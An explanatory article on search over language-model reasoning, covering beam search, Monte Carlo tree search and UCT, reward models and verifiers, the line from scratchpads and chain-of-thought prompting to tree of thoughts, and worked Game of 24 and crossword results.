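# Search over Reasoning Branches in Language Models: Its History and Its Use in Alignment

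## What does it mean to search over a model's reasoning?

Search over reasoning branches is a family of methods for getting better answers from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Ordinarily, the model writes one line of reasoning and gives the answer it leads to. Under search, a separate program has the model generate several possible next steps, scores them, continues those with good scores, and drops or postpones the rest. The best-known version, tree of thoughts, dates from 2023. The underlying algorithms are much older and come largely from planning and game-playing programs. Plaat's textbook on such programs, *Learning to Play* (2026), traces the pairing of a search function with an evaluation function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

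### Writing one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often from only the most probable ones. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats. Because sampling is random, the same prompt can yield different continuations, which a search program uses as its branches.

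*Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) calls this loop irrevocable, since a drawn token stays in place and every later token depends on it, so errors spread forward. Errors also accumulate. If each step of a solution has an independent 95% chance of being right, and any wrong step ruins the answer, a ten-step solution comes out right about 60% of the time. Real errors are not fully independent, and a model can write a later sentence that corrects an earlier one, but the earlier sentence remains in the text and still influences what follows.

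Some researchers have changed the loop itself. Gat and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to redraw recent tokens based on the tokens that follow them, and measured relative improvements of 5 to 10% on common benchmarks. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes a safety mechanism in which the model emits one marker naming the kind of violation it has just written and another giving the number of tokens to delete. Diffusion language models start from fully masked text and fill it in over several passes, so they can revise an early word late in the process. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) notes the drawback that they must reprocess the whole sequence on every pass. Search leaves the model's loop unchanged and uses a program outside it to return to earlier points in the text.

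### A tree of partial solutions

Searching over reasoning requires a unit larger than the token, because a single token rarely contains enough meaning to evaluate. The usual unit is the thought, or reasoning step, which is a short stretch of text that forms one intermediate step towards an answer. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, defines a thought operationally as whatever the model writes before it reaches a stopping condition, such as a line break or a length limit. The length of a thought is a design choice. Shorter thoughts allow finer guidance, but they produce a tree with more branches that takes more compute to search.

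Sharon illustrates the rest of the vocabulary with a toy planning problem. Three blocks stand in a tower, A on B, B on C, and C on the table. The goal is to get C onto B, and only a block with nothing on top of it may move. The first levels of the tree look like this:

- Start: A on B, B on C, C on the table
  - Move A to the table
    - Move B onto A (moving C onto B then reaches the goal)
    - Move B to the table (moving C onto B then reaches the goal)
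    - Move A back onto B (the blocks are where they started)

Each line is a node. The state at a node is the problem together with all the thoughts on the path leading to it, so the state at "Move B onto A" contains the puzzle and two moves. The three innermost lines are branches, which are alternative continuations from the same state. An evaluator scores a state or an answer. In Sharon's version, the model is prompted to estimate how many more moves are needed to reach the goal, and the program adds this estimate to the number of moves already made. "Move B onto A" gets 2 + 1 = 3, for two moves made and one remaining. An accurate evaluator would give "Move A back onto B" 2 + 3 = 5, and the program would prefer the lower total.

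Suppose the program in Sharon's example continues from "Move B onto A" and has the model generate three possible next moves: moving A onto C, moving C onto B, and moving B to the table. A checker discards the first because B is on top of A. Moving C onto B solves the puzzle and has a total of 3, while moving B to the table has a total of 4.

Reasoning in free text has far more possible next steps than a textbook puzzle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and thoughts of 20 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible next thoughts. No program can list them all, so it works with the few that the model proposes. It can sample them independently or ask for, say, five options in one response, though Sharon warns that options listed together are often less varied. Another difference is that each state is a text, and two different texts can describe the same situation. The start and the third branch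 above have identical blocks, but a program won't detect this unless it tracks the blocks themselves.

The program, not the model, holds the tree. On each call, the model receives a state as a prompt and returns a thought or a score. It retains nothing between calls, so the program backtracks by sending it an earlier state again.

### Deciding which branch to extend

Breadth-first search finishes each level before starting the next. In the blocks example, it would look at the single first move, then at all three second moves, and then find a solution among the third moves. If it generates every legal move, it always finds a solution with the fewest steps. But with three branches at every state, the tenth level alone has 59,049 states, and each one requires at least one call to the model.

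Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes, then returns to the last open alternative when it reaches a dead end. It needs little memory and can find a solution early if it happens to try a good branch first. It can also spend all its computation on a bad branch. For example, a program that begins with "Move A back onto B" may lift A off and put it back indefinitely, unless it has a depth limit or checks for repeated states.

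Beam search keeps breadth-first search's level-by-level order but retains only a fixed number of the best states at each level. With a beam of five and three branches per state, a ten-level search scores at most 150 candidates. The saving has a cost that Sharon spells out: once a state has fallen out of the beam, the program never reconsiders it, even if the only route to a solution ran through it. In the blocks puzzle a beam of two would keep both good second moves, provided the evaluator ranks them correctly. (Language models have long used beam search over tokens as well. That version ranks continuations by their probability, which is a poor guide to whether the reasoning is any good.)

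All of these allocate computation in a fixed pattern. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead uses the results so far to decide where to search next, and it can do so without a scorer for partial solutions. It estimates the value of a state by repeatedly completing the solution from there and averaging the outcomes. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits Rémi Coulom's 2006 work on the board game Go with introducing MCTS. According to Plaat, MCTS improved Go programs from middling to strong amateur play within a few years.

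Each round of MCTS has four phases. In selection, the program starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing the child with the highest score at each state under a rule explained below, until it reaches the edge of what it has explored. In expansion, the model writes a new thought there and the program adds the resulting state to the tree. In the rollout, the model continues from the new state to a final answer, and the evaluator scores that answer. In backpropagation, the program goes back up the path to the root, includes the new score in each state's average, and raises each state's visit count by one. A rollout from "Move A back onto B" that never reaches the goal would lower that branch's average and, slightly, the average of the first move above it.

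The selection rule has to balance exploitation, which is relying on what has worked so far, against exploration, which is trying options that have been tested little. Plaat illustrates this with two slot machines. The first pays 10 dollars with probability 0.1, and the second pays 1,000 dollars with probability 0.002. After fifty plays of each, the first has probably paid out and the second probably has not. A player going by that record would stick with the first machine, although the second pays twice as much per play on average.

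Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed in 2006 to treat every state in the tree as a row of slot machines, with one machine per branch. Their method, UCT, picks the child with the largest value of

mean value + c·√(ln N / n)

where the mean value is the child's average rollout score, n is the number of visits to the child, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c is a constant that sets how much exploration counts. The square-root term is a bonus for neglect. It shrinks as a child collects visits and grows slowly while the program is busy elsewhere. A child with no visits would mean dividing by zero, so the program first tries each child once, as the survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) describes.

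Take c = 1 and a parent with 10 visits, spread over three children whose rollouts score between 0 and 1:

| Child | Mean value | Visits (n) | √(ln 10 / n) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 6 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| Q | 0.5 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| R | 0.1 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.17 |

P has the highest mean score, but the program tries Q next because two visits are too few to judge Q reliably. If that rollout scores 0, Q's mean falls to 0.33 and its total to 1.227. P's total has risen slightly to 1.232, so the program visits P next. With c = 0.1, the program would have chosen P over Q from the start, because P's total would have been 0.66 and Q's 0.61.

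Plaat gives 1 and 0.1 as typical starting values for the exploration constant in Go programs and mentions 5 for AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The best value depends on the search budget, and a short search should explore less. In experiments Plaat describes that used MCTS to simplify a large polynomial, a constant of about 0.4 worked best with 300 expansions, and values between 0.7 and 1.2 worked best with 3,000.

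Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of UCT picking the wrong first move falls to zero as the number of rounds grows. On random game trees, their program found the right move with about as many evaluations as alpha-beta, the standard method for two-player games, whereas sampling moves uniformly still produced a sizeable error rate. The proof assumes that each state has a fixed set of actions and that average payoffs converge. Language models fit these assumptions badly because, as Sharon points out, expanding the same state twice yields different thoughts, and the value estimates may not stabilise. The theorem is therefore a good reason to try UCT on reasoning steps, but it doesn't guarantee that UCT will work there. Even where the theorem holds, the "right" move is only the one the evaluator scores highest.

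### Where the scores come from

The easiest evaluator to set up is a prompted language model, since it requires no training. The program shows the model the reasoning so far and asks for a rating from 0 to 10, or for a verdict such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", which the program converts to a number. It can also ask the model which of several sibling branches is best. This is often easier for the model, but it only ranks the siblings, so the result can't be used to compare states from different parts of the tree. The evaluator can be the same model that wrote the reasoning, but it may well overlook its own errors.

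In some tasks, a program can judge the result. Unit tests can check code, a simulator can run a plan, and arithmetic can confirm that an expression equals 24. These checks are far more reliable than a model's judgment, but they usually come only at the end. None of the implementations Sharon compared used a program to score unfinished reasoning; any such scores came from a model. Relying on a model's scores removes a guarantee that classical search depends on. The A* algorithm, for instance, is certain to find the shortest path if it never overestimates the remaining distance, but nobody can guarantee that a language model's estimates meet this condition.

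Reward models, which are trained to score text by human preference, correctness or safety, fall between prompts and programs. An outcome reward model scores only finished answers, while a process reward model scores partial reasoning step by step. A solution might have a sign error in the second line and another in the fifth that cancels it. An outcome reward model trained on correctness should rate this solution highly because the answer is right, but a process reward model should mark it down at the second line. Beam search must rank unfinished states, so of the two, it needs a process reward model. MCTS can use an outcome reward model because each rollout turns an unfinished state into a finished answer. Wei and colleagues note that process reward models depend on expensive step-by-step labels, and that attempts to automate the labelling have stayed within narrow domains such as mathematics.

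Best-of-N, the simplest search, samples N complete answers and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest, so the evaluator only has to score finished answers. It is a tree of depth one, with a complete answer at the end of each of its N branches. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) classes it as parallel scaling, whose success depends on coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct, and on the quality of the selection. If each answer has a 20% chance of being right and the samples are independent, ten samples contain a right answer 89% of the time, but an evaluator that chooses at random still returns a right answer only 20% of the time. Sampling more answers therefore helps only if the evaluator chooses better than chance. A larger N also makes it more likely that some answer will score well without being good, a problem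 known as over-optimisation.

Best-of-N wastes more computation than a deeper tree search because it completes answers even when their first line is wrong. Its advantage is that it doesn't require judging half-finished arguments.

### What alignment adds

Alignment here means making a model's behaviour follow intended values and instructions, so that it does what its users and developers legitimately ask and declines to cause harm. Using search for alignment mostly changes the evaluator, which now scores safety, honesty or obedience to an instruction, alone or alongside correctness. These are harder to score than arithmetic because no unit test can establish that a refusal was appropriate. Search can run while the model is answering, to steer a fixed model towards a better response. It can run beforehand to make training data, with the better branches serving as examples to imitate or as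 the preferred half of a comparison. It can also run during training, where the model being trained generates the search trees and the scores of their branches become its reward. Wei and colleagues stress that a reward used while answering guides a single problem and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas a reward used in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, changes them durably. An evaluator that overrates a harmful answer therefore spoils one response when it is used during answering, but can affect every later response when it is used in training.

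## How did prompting lead from single answers to trees?

The idea that solving a problem means searching a tree is almost as old as artificial intelligence. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory that would predict how well a person does on a given task and explain the processes involved. Their *Report on a general problem-solving program* (1959) described a program that worked towards a goal by setting subgoals. According to *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the theory behind this work is that people search a tree of partial solutions, and that rules of thumb called heuristics guide their choice of branch.

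Language-model researchers returned to this idea between 2020 and May 2023, mostly by changing what they put in the prompt. The scores from those years come from models that newer ones have long since replaced, so they are useful for comparing methods with each other but not for judging what models can do now.

### From answers to written steps

Before 2020, getting a model to do a new task usually meant fine-tuning it, which means training it further on many labelled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, showed that a large model could often manage with few-shot prompting, where the prompt includes a few solved examples and the model's parameters don't change. The examples paired a question with an answer, so the model had to answer straight away, and it did badly on problems that required several steps, such as adding numbers of more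 than three digits.

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed this partly to a model's fixed number of layers. If it must answer at once, it can't do more computation for a hard sum than for an easy one. They trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" first. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then gives the answer. After training on sums of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on nine and ten digits, while models with one did better the larger they were. Scratchpads also raised accuracy at evaluating polynomials, from 8.8% to 20.1% for a 137-billion-parameter model with four examples in its prompt, and from 31.8% to 50.7% for a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. But they did not always help. With only 374 programming tasks to train on, a model that traced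 each program line by line predicted the output correctly 5% of the time, compared with 10% for one that answered directly.

Training on written steps requires someone to write them, which is expensive for anything less mechanical than addition. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead put the steps into the few-shot examples in the prompt. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3, and its answer explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The same eight handwritten examples were used for four of the five arithmetic benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that became the standard test for these methods, the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 17.9% to about 57%, slightly above the previous record of 55%, which had required fine-tuning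 and a second model.

The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. To test why the method worked, Jason Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots before answering, which added tokens without content. It did about as well as with no chain, and the same happened when the reasoning came after the answer. The improvement therefore depended on the content of the steps and not on extra computation alone.

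The examples still had to be written for each kind of task. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced them with one sentence, "Let's think step by step", followed by a second prompt that asked for the final answer. This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples still did better, scoring 93.0% and 48.7%. The new prompt did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions, and some baseline scores depended heavily on wording. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, direct answering scored 12.7% with one phrase for extracting the answer and 54.3% with another.

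### Why one chain is fragile

A chain of thought lets the model reason through more steps, but any of them can go wrong. If each step is right 95% of the time, as in the earlier example, ten steps are all right only about 60% of the time. Jason Wei's team read 50 chains that had led one model to wrong answers on GSM8K and found that 46% were correct except for a calculation error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step.

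*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) provides measurements to compare with the simple calculation. The task was to join the last letters of the words in a list, so "think, machine" gives "ke". The middle row below shows what the results would be if the model were as reliable per word on long lists as on lists of four.

| Words in the list | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
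|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, measured | 84.2% | 69.2% | 50.2% | 39.8% | 31.8% |
| Constant reliability per word | 84.2% | 77% | 71% | 65% | 60% |
| Least-to-most prompting, measured | 94.0% | 88.4% | 83.0% | 76.4% | 74.0% |

Accuracy on the measured chains falls much faster with length than it would if errors were independent. This is probably partly because the examples in the prompt had only two or three words, so longer lists were also unfamiliar. Accuracy on GSM8K also falls, from 76.7% on problems that take two steps to 39.1% on those that take five or more.

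### Sampling whole solutions

Since any single chain may fail, one response is to sample many. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues did this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), before chain-of-thought prompting existed. They built GSM8K, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on its written solutions, and observed that such models "have no mechanism to correct their own errors" once a solution goes wrong. To address this, they trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

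The verifier learned from 100 sampled solutions to each training problem, each labelled by whether its final answer was right. At test time, the model generated 100 solutions to each new problem and the verifier selected the one it scored highest, a form of best-of-N. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. Adding the verifier improved results about as much as making the model thirty times larger.

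Two weaknesses were already visible. Labelling solutions by their final answer rewards those that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Accuracy also improved only up to about 400 samples per problem and then declined, an early measurement of over-optimisation. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to solutions that the verifier wrongly scored highly. The verifiers produced a score after every token, so they could in principle have judged unfinished solutions, but Cobbe and colleagues used them to rank finished ones.

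They also extrapolated that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% for a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a verifier. Without the verifier, the model reached 68.2% after training on problems and solutions generated by GPT-3.5.

Verifiers need labelled problems and a training run. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, removed both by letting the samples vote. The program samples m chains of thought, reads off their final answers a₁ to aₘ, and returns

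arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where the sum runs over the m samples and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise. If five chains end in 18, 26, 18, 14 and 18, the answer 18 has a count of 3 and wins. The method relies on wrong chains disagreeing with each other more than right ones do. With 40 samples per question, PaLM rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. UL2, a much weaker model with 20 billion parameters, only rose from 4.1% to 7.3%.

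Voting fails when errors are systematic. If the model reaches the right answer 30% of the time but makes the same misreading and reaches one wrong answer 40% of the time, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which excludes essays and most advice. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its chain, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% accuracy, no better than a plain count. The probabilities were nearly equal across chains, so they did little to distinguish good reasoning from bad.

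Verifiers and voting don't change the reasoning chains. If 40 chains share a good first half and then go wrong in different ways, neither method can return to the halfway point and try again.

### Smaller problems and early trees

Least-to-most prompting, the method in the last row of the table, addresses the length of the chain. The aim was to solve problems harder than the examples in the prompt, where chain-of-thought prompting tends to fail. The model first splits the problem into easier subproblems, then solves them in order, with each earlier answer included in the next prompt. To join the last letters of "think, machine, learning", it takes the result for the first two words, "ke", and adds "g". On SCAN, which asks for commands such as "look thrice after jump" to be translated into sequences of actions, accuracy rose from 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting to 99.7% with least-to-most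 prompting.

The method helped far less on word problems. GSM8K accuracy rose from 60.9% to 62.4%, improving by six points on problems of five or more steps and falling by two points on the shortest. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve nearly all the problems it had failed when a person supplied the decomposition. The hard part was finding the right decomposition, and the method commits to the first one the model proposes.

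Other work had begun to compare alternatives before choosing one. *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) introduced a decoder that does this one token at a time. Ordinary decoding ranks a candidate token using only the text so far. This decoder also generates a short continuation from each candidate and adds an estimate of the future score, as A\* search does. In one example, the sentence must include the word "snow". "Summer" is the likelier next word, but the decoder ranks "winter" higher because its continuation is more likely to reach "snow". On a test of writing sentences from a given set of words, an off-the-shelf GPT-2 with this decoder matched reference sentences better than a fine-tuned GPT-2 with the same group's earlier decoder (28.6 against 26.7 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap). Checking whether a sentence contains a required word is much easier than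 checking whether an argument holds.

In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) built a tree of explanations to answer true-or-false questions. They had noticed that models contradict themselves. GPT-3, for example, answered "true" both to the statement that one comes before zero and to the statement that it comes after. Their program therefore asks the model to explain why a claim is true and also why it is false. It then asks the model whether each explanation is true and whether its negation is true. If the model answers "true" to one and "false" to the other, that branch stops. Otherwise the explanation becomes a new claim to explain both ways, down to a depth of two. The program discards branches that never reach a consistent statement.

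The remaining statements constrain each other. For example, the model might justify answering "false" to "Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*" by saying that he is a character in *Star Trek*. If the model consistently judges that explanation true, accepting it counts against the original claim. Each constraint has a weight, and a standard logic solver labels the statements true or false to maximize the total weight of the constraints satisfied. With GPT-3, the method scored 72.5% on the commonsense benchmark Com2Sense, compared with 61.4% for self-consistency. Some of that advantage may come from a separately trained model that judged whether statements entailed or contradicted each other. Self-consistency did not use such a model.

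The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) credits tree of thoughts with introducing alternative candidate states, which scratchpads and chains of thought lack. Maieutic prompting kept competing branches a year before tree of thoughts, but its nodes were explanations to test rather than partial solutions to extend.

### May 2023

Four papers that searched over partial solutions appeared within the same month. Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, aimed at the accumulation of errors along a chain. Their program runs beam search over reasoning steps and has the model check each step by answering a multiple-choice question about whether it is correct. A chain's score is the product, over its steps, of

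P^λ · C^(1−λ)

where P is the probability of the model writing the step, C is the probability it gives to the option "correct", and λ sets the balance. With λ = 0.5, a step with P = 0.4 and C = 0.9 scores 0.60, while a likelier but more doubtful step with P = 0.6 and C = 0.3 scores 0.42. The program draws the surviving chains at random, favouring high scores, so that the beam doesn't fill up with near-copies.

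With Codex, a GPT-3 descendant trained on code, the guided search reached 85.5% on GSM8K, compared with 80.4% for self-consistency, but it used about 550,000 tokens per problem, compared with 7,400. A more informative comparison gave both methods similar numbers of tokens on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The guided search solved 46.1% with 12,600 tokens, and self-consistency solved 41.8% with 13,900. In the same comparison, the guided search did worse than plain chain of thought on commonsense questions.

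Long (2023), in *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought*, separately proposed a system with almost the same name as Yao and colleagues' method. Long criticized ordinary generation because it doesn't check each step and can't go back. In his system, the model only proposes the next partial solution. A checker tests it, a memory stores the tree, and a controller returns the search to the parent state if the checker rejects a state or if more than five continuations have been tried without reaching a solution.

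Long tested this with GPT-3.5 on small Sudoku-like grids, ten of each size. The tree method solved all ten 3×3 grids, nine 4×4 and eight 5×5, while prompts with worked examples solved about half of the grids in the two larger sizes. The sample was small, and the comparison favoured the tree method because it had up to 100 rounds and a checker that knew the rules, while the other prompts had one attempt and no checker. The experiment shows that backtracking with reliable feedback helps, but not how much of the gain comes from the tree itself.

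Yao and colleagues used breadth-first or depth-first search over partial solutions, which the model itself rated or compared. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) had the model predict the state each action would lead to and used Monte Carlo tree search to plan over those predictions.

In all four systems an outside program runs the search, but the model's influence over it differs. Long's controller uses fixed rules and a checker, so the model's mistakes can waste rounds but cannot get an invalid grid accepted. However, someone must write a checker for every kind of problem, which is feasible for Sudoku but not for most questions people ask. In the systems of Xie and colleagues and Yao and colleagues, the model's judgments determine which branches are kept. These systems can be used where no checker exists, but an error the model cannot recognise can misdirect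 the search as well as make a step wrong.

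## How does tree of thoughts work, and what did it show?

In tree of thoughts, the same language model generates possible next thoughts and evaluates the states they lead to. Yao and colleagues ran their experiments in May 2023 on GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, without training it further. They chose three tasks that GPT-4 did poorly on: an arithmetic puzzle, a constrained writing exercise and small crosswords.

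### Four design choices

Applying tree of thoughts to a new task requires deciding how large a thought is, how the model generates candidate thoughts, how it evaluates them, and which algorithm searches the tree.

A thought should be small enough for the model to produce several good and different ones, but large enough for it to judge whether each one is likely to lead to a solution. Yao and colleagues used one equation per thought for arithmetic, one word for crosswords, and a short plan for a whole passage of writing.

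When thoughts are long, such as plans for a piece of writing, the program samples them independently, because two samples are rarely the same. Independent samples of short thoughts, such as single equations, often repeat each other, so the program instead prompts the model to list several options in one response.

For the puzzles, the model scores each state separately. The prompt encourages it to try a few quick completions and to use common sense, for example that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to make 24. When a state is hard to score alone, such as a plan for a story, the model compares all the candidates and votes for the best. The program can repeat the scoring or voting and add up the results, which takes more computation but reduces noise. Earlier search programs relied on hand-written rules, as the chess computer Deep Blue did, or on a trained evaluator, as AlphaGo did. Tree of thoughts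 needs neither because it prompts the language model to evaluate the states.

Yao and colleagues tried two search algorithms and left A\* and MCTS to later work. What they call breadth-first search is really beam search with a beam of b states. The starting set S₀ contains just the problem. At each level t, the program does the following:

1. It has the model generate up to k thoughts from every state in Sₜ₋₁, and appends each thought z to its state s to form a new state [s, z].
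2. It has the model evaluate every new state, which gives each one a value V.
3. It puts the b states with the highest values into Sₜ and discards the rest.

After the last level, the model writes a final answer from the highest-valued state.

In the depth-first version, the program tries the candidates at a state in order, from most to least promising. If a candidate's value is above a fixed threshold, the program repeats the procedure from there before trying any sibling. Otherwise, it prunes the candidate and everything below it. It records an output when it reaches the depth limit, and it returns to the parent once it has tried every candidate at a state. Because of the threshold, it can reject all the candidates at a state, whereas the breadth-first version keeps b states however bad they are.

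### The Game of 24, worked through

The Game of 24 asks the player to combine four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once, to make 24. Each thought is an equation that replaces two numbers with one, so a solution always takes three thoughts. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair can be combined in six ways, counting both orders of subtraction and division. That gives 36 options for the first thought, 18 for the second and 6 for the third, so the full tree has at most 3,888 paths.

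The program shows GPT-4 the remaining numbers and asks for possible next steps, then asks it three times whether each resulting set of numbers can reach 24. Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025) reproduces the prompts and the scoring rule from the official code. A verdict of "sure" counts 20, "likely" counts 1 and "impossible" counts 0.001, and the program adds up the three verdicts. An accurate evaluator would score four of the first moves like this:

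| First thought | Numbers left | Route to 24 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | (10 − 4) × 4 | 60 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | (13 − 9) × 6 | 60 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | (9 − 3) × 4 | 60 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | none | 0.003 |

The last branch should be pruned because 10, 13 and 13 cannot make 24. Combining the two 13s gives 26, 0, 169 or 1, and none of these makes 24 with the 10. Combining the 10 with a 13 gives 23, 3, −3, 130, 1.3 or about 0.77, and none of these makes 24 with the other 13. In Yao and colleagues' illustration, GPT-4 tries only two combinations, gets 39 and 36, and concludes that the numbers are too big. It is right to reject the branch, but its argument is weak because the same numbers can also give results below 24, such as 13 + 13 − 10 = 16.

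Suppose the program continues from 4, 4 and 10. Of the ten different moves available, only 10 − 4 = 6 can still lead to 24, as it leaves 4 and 6. Adding the two 4s leaves 8 and 10, which cannot make 24, so the evaluator should rank that state lower. The third thought is 4 × 6 = 24, and one more call to the model combines the three equations into (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

The scoring rule makes a mistaken "sure" expensive. A dead state with one such verdict and two of "impossible" scores just over 20, while a solvable state that gets "likely" three times scores 3. Keeping five states per level gives the solvable one a chance to survive anyway. (The example is also easier for GPT-4 than a new puzzle would be. The prompt for final answers includes 4, 9, 10 and 13 with a solution, and the evaluation prompt lists 4, 4 and 10 as "sure".)

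Most of the model calls are for evaluation. When the program keeps five states per level, it needs only 11 calls to propose thoughts: one for the original puzzle and five at each of the next two levels. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the search visits about 70 nodes per puzzle, so three verdicts per node add up to about 210.

### Results on the three tasks

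For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues tested on the puzzles ranked 901 to 1,000 in a set of 1,362 ordered by how long people take to solve them.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Up to 10 revisions, with feedback on whether the answer is right | 27% |
| Tree of thoughts, one state kept per level | 45% |
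| Tree of thoughts, five states kept per level | 74% |

About 60% of the chains had already failed after their first equation. A chain that opens with "4 + 9" has failed within three words and can recover only by starting again.

The most informative row is for the search that keeps one state per level. It follows a single path, as a chain does, but compares several candidates before each step. Comparing candidates accounts for 41 of the 70 percentage points between chain of thought and the full method, and keeping several states per level accounts for the other 29. If the risk of losing the solution were the same at all three levels, a 45% success rate would mean keeping a solvable state about 77% of the time at each level, and a 74% rate would mean about 90%.

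The writing task supplies four random sentences and asks for a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. GPT-4 writes five plans and votes five times for the best, then writes five passages from that plan and votes again. Over 100 inputs, GPT-4 rated the passages 7.56 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 6.93 for chain of thought and 6.19 for direct answers. These ratings are biased towards the tree because GPT-4 had also chosen the tree's passages. The better evidence is a blind comparison in which some of the paper's authors preferred the tree's passage in 41 pairs and the chain's in 21, and found 38 about equal. However, having GPT-4 revise its direct answers up to five times raised their rating from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above the tree's.

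The crosswords have a five-by-five grid and ten clues. A solution takes up to ten thoughts, so the search is depth-first. It stops after 100 steps. GPT-4 proposes words for the open clues along with its confidence in each. After every word, it checks whether the remaining clues still have possible answers given the letters in place. If it judges any clue impossible, the program prunes the branch and goes back. The final output is the deepest state the search reached.

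| Version | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of thoughts | 60% | 4 of 20 |
| Without pruning | 41.5% | 1 of 20 |
| Without backtracking | 20% | 1 of 20 |
| Tree of thoughts, best state picked by an oracle | 67.5% | 7 of 20 |

With 20 puzzles, a score of four is consistent with a true success rate of about 8% to 42%, and the difference between four and one could be chance. The word counts are a better guide because each version had 200 words to fill. They suggest that backtracking matters more than pruning, because the search without backtracking did little better than a chain of thought.

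Pruning helped on average but also removed correct solutions. The version without pruning found the correct grid for four puzzles, including three that the full method had failed to solve, but it output only one of the four. GPT-4 rejected some of the rare words in small crosswords, such as the obsolete "agend", which it took for a misspelling of "agenda". Separately, the oracle row shows that in three puzzles the search had found the complete solution, but the rule for choosing the final output did not select it.

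### How much of the gain comes from the tree?

The comparison of 4% with 74% is between a single chain and a search that makes over 200 calls. For a fairer test, Yao and colleagues sampled 100 chains per puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any chain was right. This solved 49% of the puzzles. It amounts to best-of-N with an oracle, a judge that always recognises a correct answer.

Each puzzle cost $0.47 with the 100 chains and $0.74 with the tree, although the chains generated more text, about 6,700 tokens compared with 5,500. The tree makes many short calls, and each one resends a prompt full of worked examples. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4's price in August 2023 as $0.06 per 1,000 generated tokens. At that rate, the tree's output cost only $0.33 per puzzle, and the rest of the cost was presumably for input.

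Using an oracle is fair in this game because a few lines of code can check that an expression equals 24 and uses each number once. On these figures, the two methods cost almost the same per solved puzzle, $0.96 for the chains and $1.00 for the tree.

The tree still solves puzzles that more chains probably would not. If each chain had an independent 4% chance on every puzzle, 100 chains would include a correct one 98% of the time. The measured rate was 49%, so the successes are concentrated in some puzzles, and chains almost never solve about half of the puzzles. The tree's budget would pay for about 157 chains. If the success rate kept rising with the logarithm of the number of chains, as it roughly did up to 100, the extra 57 would add four or five points, far short of the 25 needed to match the tree.

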